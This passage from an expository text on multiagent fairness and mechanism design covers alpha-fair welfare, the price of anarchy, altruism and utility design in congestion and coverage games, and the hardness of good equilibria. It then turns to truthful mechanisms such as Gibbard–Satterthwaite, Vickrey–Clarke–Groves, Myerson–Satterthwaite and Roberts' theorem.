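One way to choose α is to ask people which trades they would accept. Suppose one agent has four times another's utility, and people would take at most 2 units from the better-off agent to give the worse-off one 1. Then 4^α = 2, so α is ½. But the same people might also stop at 2 units when the better-off agent has 100 times as much, which implies an α of only about 0.15. No single α fits both answers, but rank weights of ⅔ for the worse-off agent and ⅓ for the better-off one would. People may also answer out of self-interest, since A's owner would vote for α = 0 and B's owner for the largest α available. It would be better to ask them before they know which agent they will own.

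A designer could instead calculate the results for many values of α and choose among them. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest limiting one of the two prices, or picking the α that makes them roughly equal. With four agents who have equal maximums, the worst-case prices are roughly equal when α is about 2. In the air traffic data for May 2005, using that value would have meant losing 7.6% of the total savings and about 4% of the worst-off airline's. For the hour, the two prices are equal when α is 1.

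They prefer worst-case curves to ones based on past data, because airlines would argue about which days to include. This is a reasonable concern, but the worst case can be misleading. A manager who refused to risk losing more than 20% of the total would have to choose an α of about 0.6, although even maximin lost less than 9% when they measured flight delays.

Siddique and colleagues postpone the choice in a different way, by training one neural network to handle many sets of preference weights. Users choose among fair policies after training, when they can see what each option would mean. This is useful when their priorities are unknown or likely to change.

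*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2024) replaces α with a required level of equality, measured by Jain's index. The index is the square of the total utility divided by n times the sum of the squared utilities. It equals 1 when everyone has the same utility and 1/n when one agent has everything. The designer maximises efficiency among the outcomes that reach the required level. Sundar and colleagues prove that a stricter requirement never raises the best achievable efficiency, which makes the trade-off easy to plot.

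However, requiring a minimum level of equality can lead to levelling down. Suppose A can have up to 10 and B up to 4, and neither affects the other. Jain's index for (10, 4) is about 0.84. If the designer requires 0.9 and maximises the total, the result is (8, 4), so A loses 2 and B gains nothing. Every alpha-fair function would choose (10, 4).

Axioms can also narrow the choice. Suppose there are at least three agents, all with positive utilities, and we want a continuous ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the Pigou–Dalton principle. If the ranking must stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, it has to be alpha-fair for some α. This supports using the family but doesn't determine α. If the ranking must also stay the same when each agent's utility is rescaled separately, as Nash required, α must be 1.

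Chen and Hooker object that this last requirement rules out the comparisons between agents that we need to judge fairness. Their objection is strong for airlines, whose delays are all measured in minutes, but weaker for two programs whose owners chose their reward scales independently, because those rewards can't be meaningfully compared anyway.

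## How far self-interested play falls short of the group's best

Self-interested agents can fall short of the social optimum, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they get a total payoff of 4 instead of 6. Computer scientists measure such losses with two ratios. The price of anarchy compares the social optimum with the worst Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best one.

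If the agents have costs, such as travel times, the ratio is the equilibrium's total cost divided by the lowest possible total. It is at least 1, and a larger number is worse. If they have payoffs, many authors divide the equilibrium's welfare by the highest possible welfare, so the ratio is at most 1 and a smaller number is worse. (Others invert this ratio, so 2 and ½ can describe the same loss.) The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both prices are 4/6, or about 0.67.

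Both prices depend on the welfare function. Suppose A and B each choose whether to request the hour of computing time, and the machine divides it equally among those who ask. Asking is always better than not asking, so both ask and get utilities of (2, ½). The total is 2.5 out of a possible 4, a ratio of 0.625. The smaller utility is 0.5 out of a possible 0.8, which is also 0.625. But the even split has the largest possible product of utilities, so the ratio under Nash welfare is 1.

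### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers, each a tiny part of the traffic, travel from one town to another by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium everybody takes it and the trip lasts an hour. If only half the drivers took it, they would arrive in 30 minutes while the others still needed an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. When a fraction x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average is x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest at x = ½. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3.

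The even split makes half the drivers better off and nobody worse off, but it is unstable, because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. A planner who knew how much drivers value their time could stabilise it with a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any road network in which delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of that traffic.

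With only two drivers, the best and worst equilibria differ. Suppose the narrow road takes half an hour per driver on it. If both drivers use it, each needs an hour, for a total of two hours. If one of them moves to the wide road, the total falls to an hour and a half. The driver who moved needs an hour on either road, so has no reason to switch back. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1.

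### Bounding the worst equilibrium

A designer rarely knows which game the agents will play, so researchers look for limits that hold for a whole class of games. In a linear congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource rises linearly with its number of users. The price of anarchy for this class is 5/2, which exceeds 4/3 because a single agent here can be a large part of the traffic on several resources.

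*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example in which the total delay under self-interested play reaches 5/2 times the lowest possible. Three agents each have their own main road and side road, and the delay on every road equals its number of users. Each agent can use its own two roads, or take a detour over the other agents' two main roads and one of their side roads. If all three use their own roads, each has a delay of 2, for a total of 6. If all three take detours, every main road has two users and every side road has one, so each agent has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. An agent that switched back to its own roads would share the main road with two others and the side road with one, so its delay would still be 3 + 2 = 5. No agent gains by switching alone, so the total can remain at 15.

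Roughgarden's smoothness argument proves that no linear congestion game does worse:

1. In an equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by switching alone to the strategy it would use in the social optimum.
2. Adding this up over all agents, the equilibrium's total cost is at most the sum of the costs they would face after these separate switches.
3. For every game in the class, that sum is at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the equilibrium cost, for some fixed numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1.
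4. Rearranging, the equilibrium cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimal cost.

Only the third step depends on the class of games. Suppose a road's delay equals its number of users, with x users in the equilibrium and y in the optimum. Each of the y agents, switching alone to its optimal route, would face a delay of at most x + 1 on this road, for a total of at most y(x + 1). Because x and y are whole numbers, this total is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Since y² and x² are the road's total delays in the optimum and the equilibrium, we can set λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives 5/2.

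The argument compares each agent's behavior with only one fixed alternative. It therefore also applies to agents that learn over many rounds, as long as each does about as well on average as it would have with its best fixed strategy. This is useful because finding a Nash equilibrium can take so much computation that agents may never reach one.

### Does caring about others help?

Suppose each agent maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times the total payoff, where α is its altruism level, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − α) + 6α = 3 + 3α, and defecting is worth 4(1 − α) + 5α = 4 + α. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium when α reaches ½. The threshold is the same if the other agent defects, so above ½ mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

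Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead measure a game's selfishness level, the smallest fraction of the total payoff that we must add to each agent's own payoff to make a social optimum an equilibrium. For our Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since an agent whose partner cooperates then gets 3 + 6 from cooperating and 4 + 5 from defecting, which are equal. The level is infinite in the Tragedy of the Commons, where agents overuse a shared resource such as a pasture. Near the optimum, taking slightly more barely changes the total but clearly benefits the taker, so an agent gains from some small increase however large the added fraction.

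Making the optimum an equilibrium does not remove the bad equilibria. Chen and colleagues calculated how altruism changes the limits on both the worst and the best equilibrium, always measuring the group's actual cost. The table shows their limits, as multiples of the lowest possible cost, when all agents are equally altruistic:

| | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear congestion, worst equilibrium: (5 + 4α)/(2 + α)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
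| **Linear congestion, best equilibrium: 2/(1 + α)** | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| **Cost sharing with ten agents, worst equilibrium: 10/(1 − α)** | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| **Cost sharing with ten agents, best equilibrium** | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| **Linear congestion with one resource each, worst equilibrium: 4/(3 + α)** | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The best equilibrium improves because agents who all care only about the total cannot gain by deviating from the social optimum. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium.

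The three agents on their detours show why altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. If one of them returns to its own roads, its delay stays at 5, but it slows down three users of those roads and speeds up only two users of the roads it leaves, so the total rises from 15 to 16. A selfish agent is indifferent, but an altruistic one strictly prefers to stay on the detour. The detours can therefore get worse before altruistic agents abandon them. If the delays on the main roads double, the total is 9 when everyone uses their own roads and 27 when everyone takes detours. An agent that returned alone would leave the total at 27, so even entirely altruistic agents can be stuck at three times the optimum.

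In a cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its cost equally. Suppose ten agents can use a facility that costs 1 or another that costs 10. If they all use the expensive one, each pays 1, and an agent that switched alone would also pay 1, so none has a reason to switch. Now suppose the expensive facility costs 20 and α is ½, so each agent gives the group's total cost the same weight as its own. Each agent pays 2 and could save 1 by switching, but its switch would raise the group's total by 1 because the other nine would still need the expensive facility. These effects cancel out, so the agents stay at 20 times the lowest cost. With α at 0.9, they could be stuck with a facility that costs 100 times as much as the other.

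The pattern reverses in congestion games where every agent chooses a single resource from the same list. When two drivers share the narrow road, any altruism removes the bad equilibrium, because a driver who moves to the wide road loses no time and saves the other half an hour. More generally, if no single move can lower the total in such a game, no combination of moves can either, so entirely altruistic agents always reach the optimum. If half the agents are entirely altruistic and the rest are selfish, the total in the worst equilibrium is at most 1.2 times the optimum.

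This improvement requires agents that do not randomise. If ten drivers each pick one of ten identical roads at random, and the delay on a road equals its number of users, the expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each driver takes a different road. Random choice is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because when the others choose at random, every road is equally good for the driver and for the group.

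The rising limits describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, so they do not mean that altruism usually makes things worse. Altruism helps in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-driver example. Making agents altruistic is safer when the designer can also steer them towards a good equilibrium. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning often add the group's reward to each agent's own, and these agents may also settle on a bad equilibrium.

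### Choosing the agents' objectives

Setting α = 1 makes the group's welfare every agent's only objective. As noted earlier, a designer who writes all the agents can often do better. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) studied alternative objectives for one kind of task in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*. In their model, each agent, such as a drone monitoring a wildfire, picks one site from its own list. The group's welfare is the total value of the sites with at least one drone, so a second drone at a site adds nothing.

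If every drone maximises the group's welfare, the worst equilibrium can have half the highest possible welfare, but never less. Suppose a near site and a far site are each worth 1. Drone A can cover either. Drone B can cover the near site or stay at base, which is worth nothing. If A covers the near site and B stays at base, the total is 1, and neither drone can raise it alone. A would have to move to the far site and B to the near one together to reach 2.

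The designer could set each drone's payoff to a fraction of its site's value, with the fraction depending only on how many drones are there. One option gives a drone the full value if it is alone and nothing if it shares the site. This keeps the social optimum stable, but the worst-case guarantee is still ½, because B gains nothing by joining A at the near site.

A rule by Martin Gairing also rewards drones that share a site. If up to ten drones can choose the same site, each receives the site's full value when alone, 0.418 of it when two drones share, 0.254 when three share, and so on. B now prefers 0.418 at the near site to nothing at base. When B arrives, A's reward falls to 0.418, so A leaves for the far site and the drones reach the optimum. As the number of drones grows, the rule's worst-case guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. When all drones have the same options,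 no polynomial-time algorithm that controls them centrally can guarantee more, unless P = NP.

But rewarding drones for sharing a site can also destabilise a good outcome. Suppose A can cover only a site worth 1, and B can cover the same site or another worth 0.4. The total is highest, at 1.4, when B covers the smaller site. Under Gairing's rule, B gets more by sharing the larger site (0.418), so it moves there and the total falls to 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied rules for drones that have information only about their own options and the number of drones at each site. They proved that if rewards never increase with crowding, any rule that guarantees more than half the optimum in the worst equilibrium must make the optimum unstable in some problems. Under Gairing's rule, even the best equilibrium can be as low as 63% of the optimum.

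The conflict disappears if each drone also knows the value of the best uncovered site within reach of the drones whose places it could take, directly or through a chain of moves. If that site is worth more than the best site on the drone's own list that no other drone is covering, the drone follows Gairing's rule. Otherwise, it receives a payoff only for a site it covers alone. In the example with two sites worth 1, B learns that A could reach an uncovered site, so B joins A, which makes A leave. In the example with the smaller site, no site is left uncovered once B is at the smaller one, so B has no reason to leave. With this combined rule, the worst equilibrium still has at least 63% of the highest possible welfare, and the optimum is always an equilibrium.

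The smoothness argument is poorly suited to finding such rules. Paccagnan and colleagues showed that the bounds it gives are too loose when the agents' payoffs do not add up to the group's welfare, as when two drones each receive 0.418 of a site's value. They used a linear programme to find the best payments. The programme's size depends on the number of agents, not on how many options each has, so a computer can solve it quickly.

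### What agents can see and decide together

These guarantees assume that drones can see how many others are at a site. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, extended the linear programme to agents that see only some of the others. They calculated the best possible guarantee for 15 agents in the coverage problem when some are "blind", meaning they see nobody else. One blind agent lowers the guarantee from about 63% to 50%, two lower it to 33%, and if all are blind it is 1/15. In that case, all 15 could choose the same site because it is slightly more valuable than the others.

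When any agents are blind, rewarding each agent only for what it adds to the group's welfare did as well as the best rule found. Gairing's rule therefore outperforms this simpler one only when every agent has full information.

Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when communication fails unexpectedly, using a different welfare function in which a site's value grows with the square root of the number of agents there. The payments designed for full information remained close to the best possible for every number of blind agents, though they tested only one such function, with 15 agents. Some networks may also have no equilibrium unless agents randomise, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

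Another approach is to let agents decide together. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, let every group of up to k agents change their choices jointly whenever this raises the total. In the example with the near and far sites, letting pairs decide together is enough, because A and B would move at the same time. For coverage problems with 20 agents, the guarantee rises from ½ when agents decide alone to 1 when all 20 decide together. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 190 pairs to more than a thousand groups of three, so the designer has to weigh better outcomes against more communication and computing.

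### Tolerating small temptations

A mediator such as a traffic app can coordinate agents who follow its recommendations on outcomes they would not reach independently. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies how much welfare this can add if agents tolerate small incentives to deviate. A plan's exploitability is the most any agent could gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed strategy. A plan with no such gain is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

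Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Mutual defection gives a total of 0.4. If the mediator tosses a coin to decide which agent defects while the other cooperates, the total is 1. An agent that ignored the mediator and always defected would gain 0.2 half the time, so the exploitability is 0.1. Full cooperation would raise the total to 1.2, but its exploitability is 0.4.

Liu and colleagues proved that in every game, each extra unit of exploitability adds at most as much welfare as the one before. How much the first units add depends on the payoffs. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, total welfare rises steadily from 4 to 6, by 0.2 for every 0.1 of exploitability, so the first units add no more than later ones.

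The average gain also understates the temptation to defect. After the coin toss, the agent that has to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and it could gain 0.2 by defecting too. The plan is more credible if agents commit to it before the toss, for example because their owners have installed the mediator's software.

A mediator can also help when a good equilibrium already exists. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting hares is safer if the other might not help. Liu and colleagues ran four standard learning methods on this game, and all four converged to the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hares. Their own method, which searches for the plan that leaves groups of agents with the least to gain by deviating together, reached the better equilibrium.

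### The difficulty of finding the best equilibrium

In a small game, a mediator who wants to recommend the best coarse correlated equilibrium can find it by listing every combination of strategies and solving a linear programme. But 50 agents with two strategies each have about a quadrillion combinations. Liu and colleagues proved that finding the highest welfare of any coarse correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in many large games that have short descriptions, including congestion, scheduling and network design games. Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium regardless of its welfare is much easier, since an algorithm can stop at any plan that no agent would gain by opting out of.

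Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that, even with two players, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given payoff.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can find some equilibrium of this kind for ε = 0.34. For smaller ε, we can search through strategies that mix only a few actions. With n actions per agent and a fixed ε, this search takes roughly n^(log n) steps. This is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The same search can find an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best welfare.

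Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein argued in 2015 that no algorithm could do much better at finding a near-best approximate equilibrium. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016), Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved a similar limit for values of ε up to almost ⅛. Both results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of true-or-false variables.

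That hypothesis is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a computer-checked proof. The limits on finding near-best equilibria are therefore no longer supported. This does not give us a faster way to find such equilibria, because the proofs of those limits show only that a fast equilibrium algorithm would yield a fast 3-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. There is no practical speed-up for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

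Some evidence of difficulty remains. The NP-hardness results for exact best equilibria do not rely on the hypothesis. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) describes a result by Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer that finding a near-best approximate equilibrium is as hard as finding a small hidden clique, which is a group of fully connected points planted in a random network. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds small hidden cliques.

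A weaker assumption about 3-SAT might also restore part of the limit. The proofs turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game with roughly 2^√n strategies. If 3-SAT still needs time of about 2^(n^0.9), for example, finding a near-best equilibrium must take more than polynomial time. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) makes a similar point about finding any approximate equilibrium, where a weaker assumption than the paper's main one is enough for a quasi-polynomial limit.

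The refutation also affects one of Liu and colleagues' results. Their algorithm finds good plans quickly when each agent's payoff depends on only a few others and these links form a nearly tree-like network. Its running time grows exponentially with a measure of how far the network is from a tree. They had argued that this growth was unavoidable, but they assumed a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that is now also known to be false. A faster algorithm may therefore exist for networks that are far from tree-like, but theirs still works for those that are close.

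## When agents can misreport what they want

A welfare function is only as good as the utilities that go into it, and often only the agents know them. Suppose A and B belong to different companies and each reports its utility to the scheduler. Under the sum, as we saw, B can get the whole hour by multiplying its utility by 10. Under maximin, an agent gains by reporting less. If A claims a utility of t instead of 4t, its share rises from 12 minutes to 30, and claiming t/4 would get it 48. Rescaling a utility doesn't change which split maximizes the product, but A could still raise its share by claiming a fallback it doesn't have.

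A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an outcome and, where money is available, payments. It is truthful if honest reporting is each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. Agents then don't need to guess what others will report, and the designer can assume the reports are honest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why a designer loses nothing by asking agents for reports instead of using a more elaborate procedure, such as an auction with many rounds. For any equilibrium of any game, the designer could ask each agent for its utilities, work out what it would have done in that equilibrium, and do it on the agent's behalf. No agent could gain by lying to the designer, because it could then also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. Economists call this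 the revelation principle.

### Voting without payments

A, B and C vote on the three earlier proposals for dividing the hour, first on x against y and then on the winner against z. If all three vote honestly, z wins and A gets no time. But if A, which ranks the proposals x, y, z, votes for y in the first round, y wins with the votes of A and C. It then beats z with the same two votes, and A gets 20 minutes.

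Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently that nearly every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The rule picks exactly one winner from the agents' rankings, without lotteries or payments.
2. Agents may have any ranking of the options.
3. There are at least three options, and each of them wins for some list of rankings.
4. No agent can ever get a winner it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

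The only rules that satisfy all four are dictatorships, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

The fourth premise is stronger than it looks. Suppose x wins, and then one agent changes its ranking without moving anything from below x to above it. Under a truthful rule, x must still win. If y won instead, the agent could gain by misreporting. If the old ranking puts y above x, an agent who holds it would do better by submitting the new one. If the old ranking puts x above y, so does the new one, and an agent who holds the new ranking would do better by submitting the old one.

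The proof then shrinks a powerful group to a single agent, as the proof of Arrow's theorem does. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses groups that can block an option from winning, while *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) uses groups that can make any option win by all ranking it first.

Opportunities to manipulate can be common enough to matter. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random voter who submits a random false ranking gains with non-negligible probability under every rule that is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners.

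Dropping the second premise helps, as it did with Arrow's theorem. If preferences are single-peaked and the rule chooses the median of the agents' reported favourites, no agent can gain by misreporting. Among the three bears, Papa would rather have hot porridge than warm, but he can only change the result by asking for cold. The result would then be cold, which he likes even less than warm.

Lotteries help less. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports Gibbard's 1977 result that a randomised rule that is both truthful and Pareto efficient has to pick a dictator at random. This is quite fair for the three proposals, since x, y and z each win with probability one third and every agent expects 20 minutes, but a random dictator never chooses a compromise that everybody ranks second.

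### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Voters can exaggerate for free. If money is available, the designer can make exaggeration expensive. Suppose each agent's utility is its value for the outcome, in dollars, minus what it pays. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, has two steps:

1. Choose the outcome with the highest total reported value.
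2. Charge each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the total value that the others get.

Suppose the hour is now a single slot that A values at $4 and B at $1. A gets the slot and pays $1, the value B would have gotten if A were absent, which leaves A with a utility of 3. B pays nothing because its presence doesn't change A's outcome. B could win the slot by reporting $10, but it would then pay $4 for something it values at $1. If A reported $2 instead of $4, it would still win and still pay $1, because its report affects whether it wins but not the price.

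The general argument is short. Write vᵢ(x) for agent i's true value for outcome x, Rᵢ(x) for the total value that the others report for x, and Mᵢ for the highest total the others could have reached without i. If the mechanism chooses x, agent i pays Mᵢ − Rᵢ(x), so its utility is

vᵢ(x) − [Mᵢ − Rᵢ(x)] = [vᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(x)] − Mᵢ.

The payment makes each agent want to maximise the group's total. Agent i cannot influence Mᵢ, so it wants the mechanism to maximise vᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(x), which the mechanism does if the agent reports honestly.

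### Money left over

A's dollar has to go somewhere, but if the scheduler gives it to B, B has a reason to raise its report to $3.99 and collect nearly $4. Splitting the dollar between them weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

No adjustment of the payments solves this. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) recounts the classic result that every efficient, truthful mechanism uses the form of payment named after Theodore Groves. Each agent receives the value that the others get from the outcome, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. With one slot and values a and b, the loser receives the winner's value and the winner receives nothing, so the payouts before the subtractions total the larger of a and b. To balance the budget, the two subtractions, f(b) for A and g(a) for B, must total the same amount.

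If both agents value the slot at 1, f(1) + g(1) must be 1, and if both value it at 4, f(4) + g(4) must be 4, so these four amounts add up to 5. But if one agent values the slot at 1 and the other at 4, the total subtracted must be 4 whichever agent has the higher value. This means f(1) + g(4) and f(4) + g(1) must each be 4, so the same four amounts add up to 8. They can't add up to both 5 and 8, so no choice of f and g meets all four conditions.

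Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved the general result in 1977. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) gives a version in which no rule is efficient, truthful, voluntary and budget balanced at once. Green and Laffont also proved a similar impossibility for mechanisms that may keep a surplus but cannot run a deficit. This second result does not affect the auction of a single slot, which only collects money, but it applies when agents trade with each other.

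How much welfare is lost depends on the number of agents. A designer can always balance the budget by ignoring one agent's report and giving that agent the money collected from the others. With two agents, this greatly reduces welfare. With a hundred bidders, the ignored agent would rarely have won anyway, so little welfare is lost. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) similarly concludes that the impossibility is not very restrictive when there are many agents.

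Another response is to require a weaker form of truthfulness. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty maximizes each agent's expected payoff when the others are honest and everyone knows how likely each agent's possible values are. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism can meet this standard while also being efficient and balancing its budget. Under their mechanism, however, an agent that knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part.

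### A buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether a mechanism could also be voluntary, and studied the simplest possible trade. One agent owns an object and another might buy it. Each knows its own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a known interval, in which every part has positive probability density. Both are risk neutral. If the two intervals overlap, no mechanism has all four of these properties:

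1. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.
2. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.
3. Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, once it knows its own value.
4. Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

The seller is tempted to overstate its value and the buyer to understate its own, so the mechanism has to reward both for honesty. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, if they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value s and the seller receives the buyer's value b. Each gains b − s, but the trade creates only b − s in total, so someone else has to supply the other b − s.

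If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every efficient, voluntary mechanism needs at least this large a subsidy. The average gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, so the subsidy would offset the entire gain.

Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for this case transfers the object only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. A simple game produces the same result: the two agents name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total. On average, the game achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

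To make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the other does, a designer can post a fixed price and let each agent accept or refuse it. A price of ½ captures 75% of the gains. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under some technical conditions, every truthful, voluntary and balanced mechanism for this problem amounts to a fixed price or a lottery over fixed prices.

The loss can be larger for other distributions of values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best Bayesian mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for all distributions. Losing half of the gains is serious, but much less severe than the word "impossibility" suggests.

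The assumption about probability density matters too. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads to trade in exactly that case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example and note that spreading even a little probability over the intervals makes full efficiency impossible again.

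### Which welfare functions payments can support

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule makes the sum truthful. A designer who prefers another welfare function would want a similar rule for it, but in general there isn't one. Kevin Roberts, who also classified welfare functions by what they assume about comparability, proved this in 1979. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state his premises:

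1. There are at least three outcomes, and the rule chooses each of them for some reports.
2. An agent's values for the outcomes can be any real numbers.
3. An agent's utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment.
4. The rule does not randomise, and some system of payments makes it truthful.

The rule must then choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome:

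λ₁v₁(x) + λ₂v₂(x) + … + λₙvₙ(x) + c(x).

The weights λᵢ cannot be negative or all zero, and neither the weights nor the bonuses c(x) can depend on the reports. Putting all the weight on one agent gives a dictatorship. Payments therefore allow more rules than the dictatorships left by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but only rules that maximize weighted sums of this kind.

To see what goes wrong with maximin, suppose B values outcome x at 2 and outcome y at 5, and consider two possibilities for A:

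| | A's value for x | A's value for y | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is badly off** | 1 | 0 | x |
| **A is well off** | 7 | 4 | y |

A prefers x in both cases. Let p be the extra amount A must pay if the rule chooses x instead of y. This amount can depend on B's report but not on A's, since otherwise A would submit whichever report got it the same outcome for less. When A is badly off, x is worth only 1 more to it than y, so it will report honestly only if p is at most 1. When A is well off, x is worth 3 more, so p must be at least 3 to stop it from pretending to be badly off, and no p can meet both conditions.

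An agent's response to prices reveals how much more it values one outcome than another, but not how well off it is. Mishra and Sen use this fact to show that a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike also ranks lists of utilities, and that adding a constant to one agent's utilities never changes the ranking. As we saw earlier, a designer who can compare agents' gains but not their utility levels faces the same restriction, and in both cases it leads to the weighted sum.

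A designer with egalitarian aims can therefore give larger weights to agents already known to be badly off, but cannot favour agents because they report being badly off. Bonuses are also a crude tool. If the choice is between giving the hour to A, giving it to B and splitting it evenly, a bonus of 2 for the even split raises its score from 2.5 to 4.5, above the 4 from giving A everything. The bonus would stay at 2 even if the agents' circumstances became more unequal.

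The second premise is demanding, and weakening it sometimes allows other rules. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule for two agents with values between 0 and 1 that does not maximise any weighted sum with bonuses. But they prove that a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike must maximise a weighted sum, even when values are limited to an open interval like this one.

Weakening the third premise makes matters worse. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) study agents for whom the extra amount they would pay for one outcome over another depends on how much they are already paying. A company that has to borrow to pay large bills, for example, doesn't value every dollar equally. Suppose the designer must allow for even one such type of agent alongside all the ordinary ones. Then any truthful, voluntary mechanism that does not randomise, can choose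 every outcome and never pays agents is a dictatorship, in which one agent picks its favourite outcome given a fixed price for each.

### The busiest machine

In 1999 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen posed a scheduling problem that quantifies the conflict between truthfulness and egalitarian aims. Each of m machines has a different owner, and only the owner knows how long the machine would take on each job. The designer assigns the jobs and pays the owners, whose utility is their payment minus their machine's working time. The aim is to minimise the largest load, so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Like maximin, this objective depends only on the worst result.

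The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule minimises total working time, so it gives each job to the machine that does it fastest. Suppose there are ten machines and ten jobs, and machine 1 needs 1 hour for any job while the others need 1.01. The rule gives machine 1 all ten jobs, which take it 10 hours, although one job per machine would finish in 1.01. The delay hurts the customer waiting for the results, but not machine 1's owner, who is paid 1.01 for each job. With m machines and m jobs, the ratio of the rule's largest load to the best possible largest load approaches m as the other machines' time per job approaches 1 hour. The ratio can never exceed m, because the rule's largest load is at most its total working time, which is at most m times the best possible largest load.

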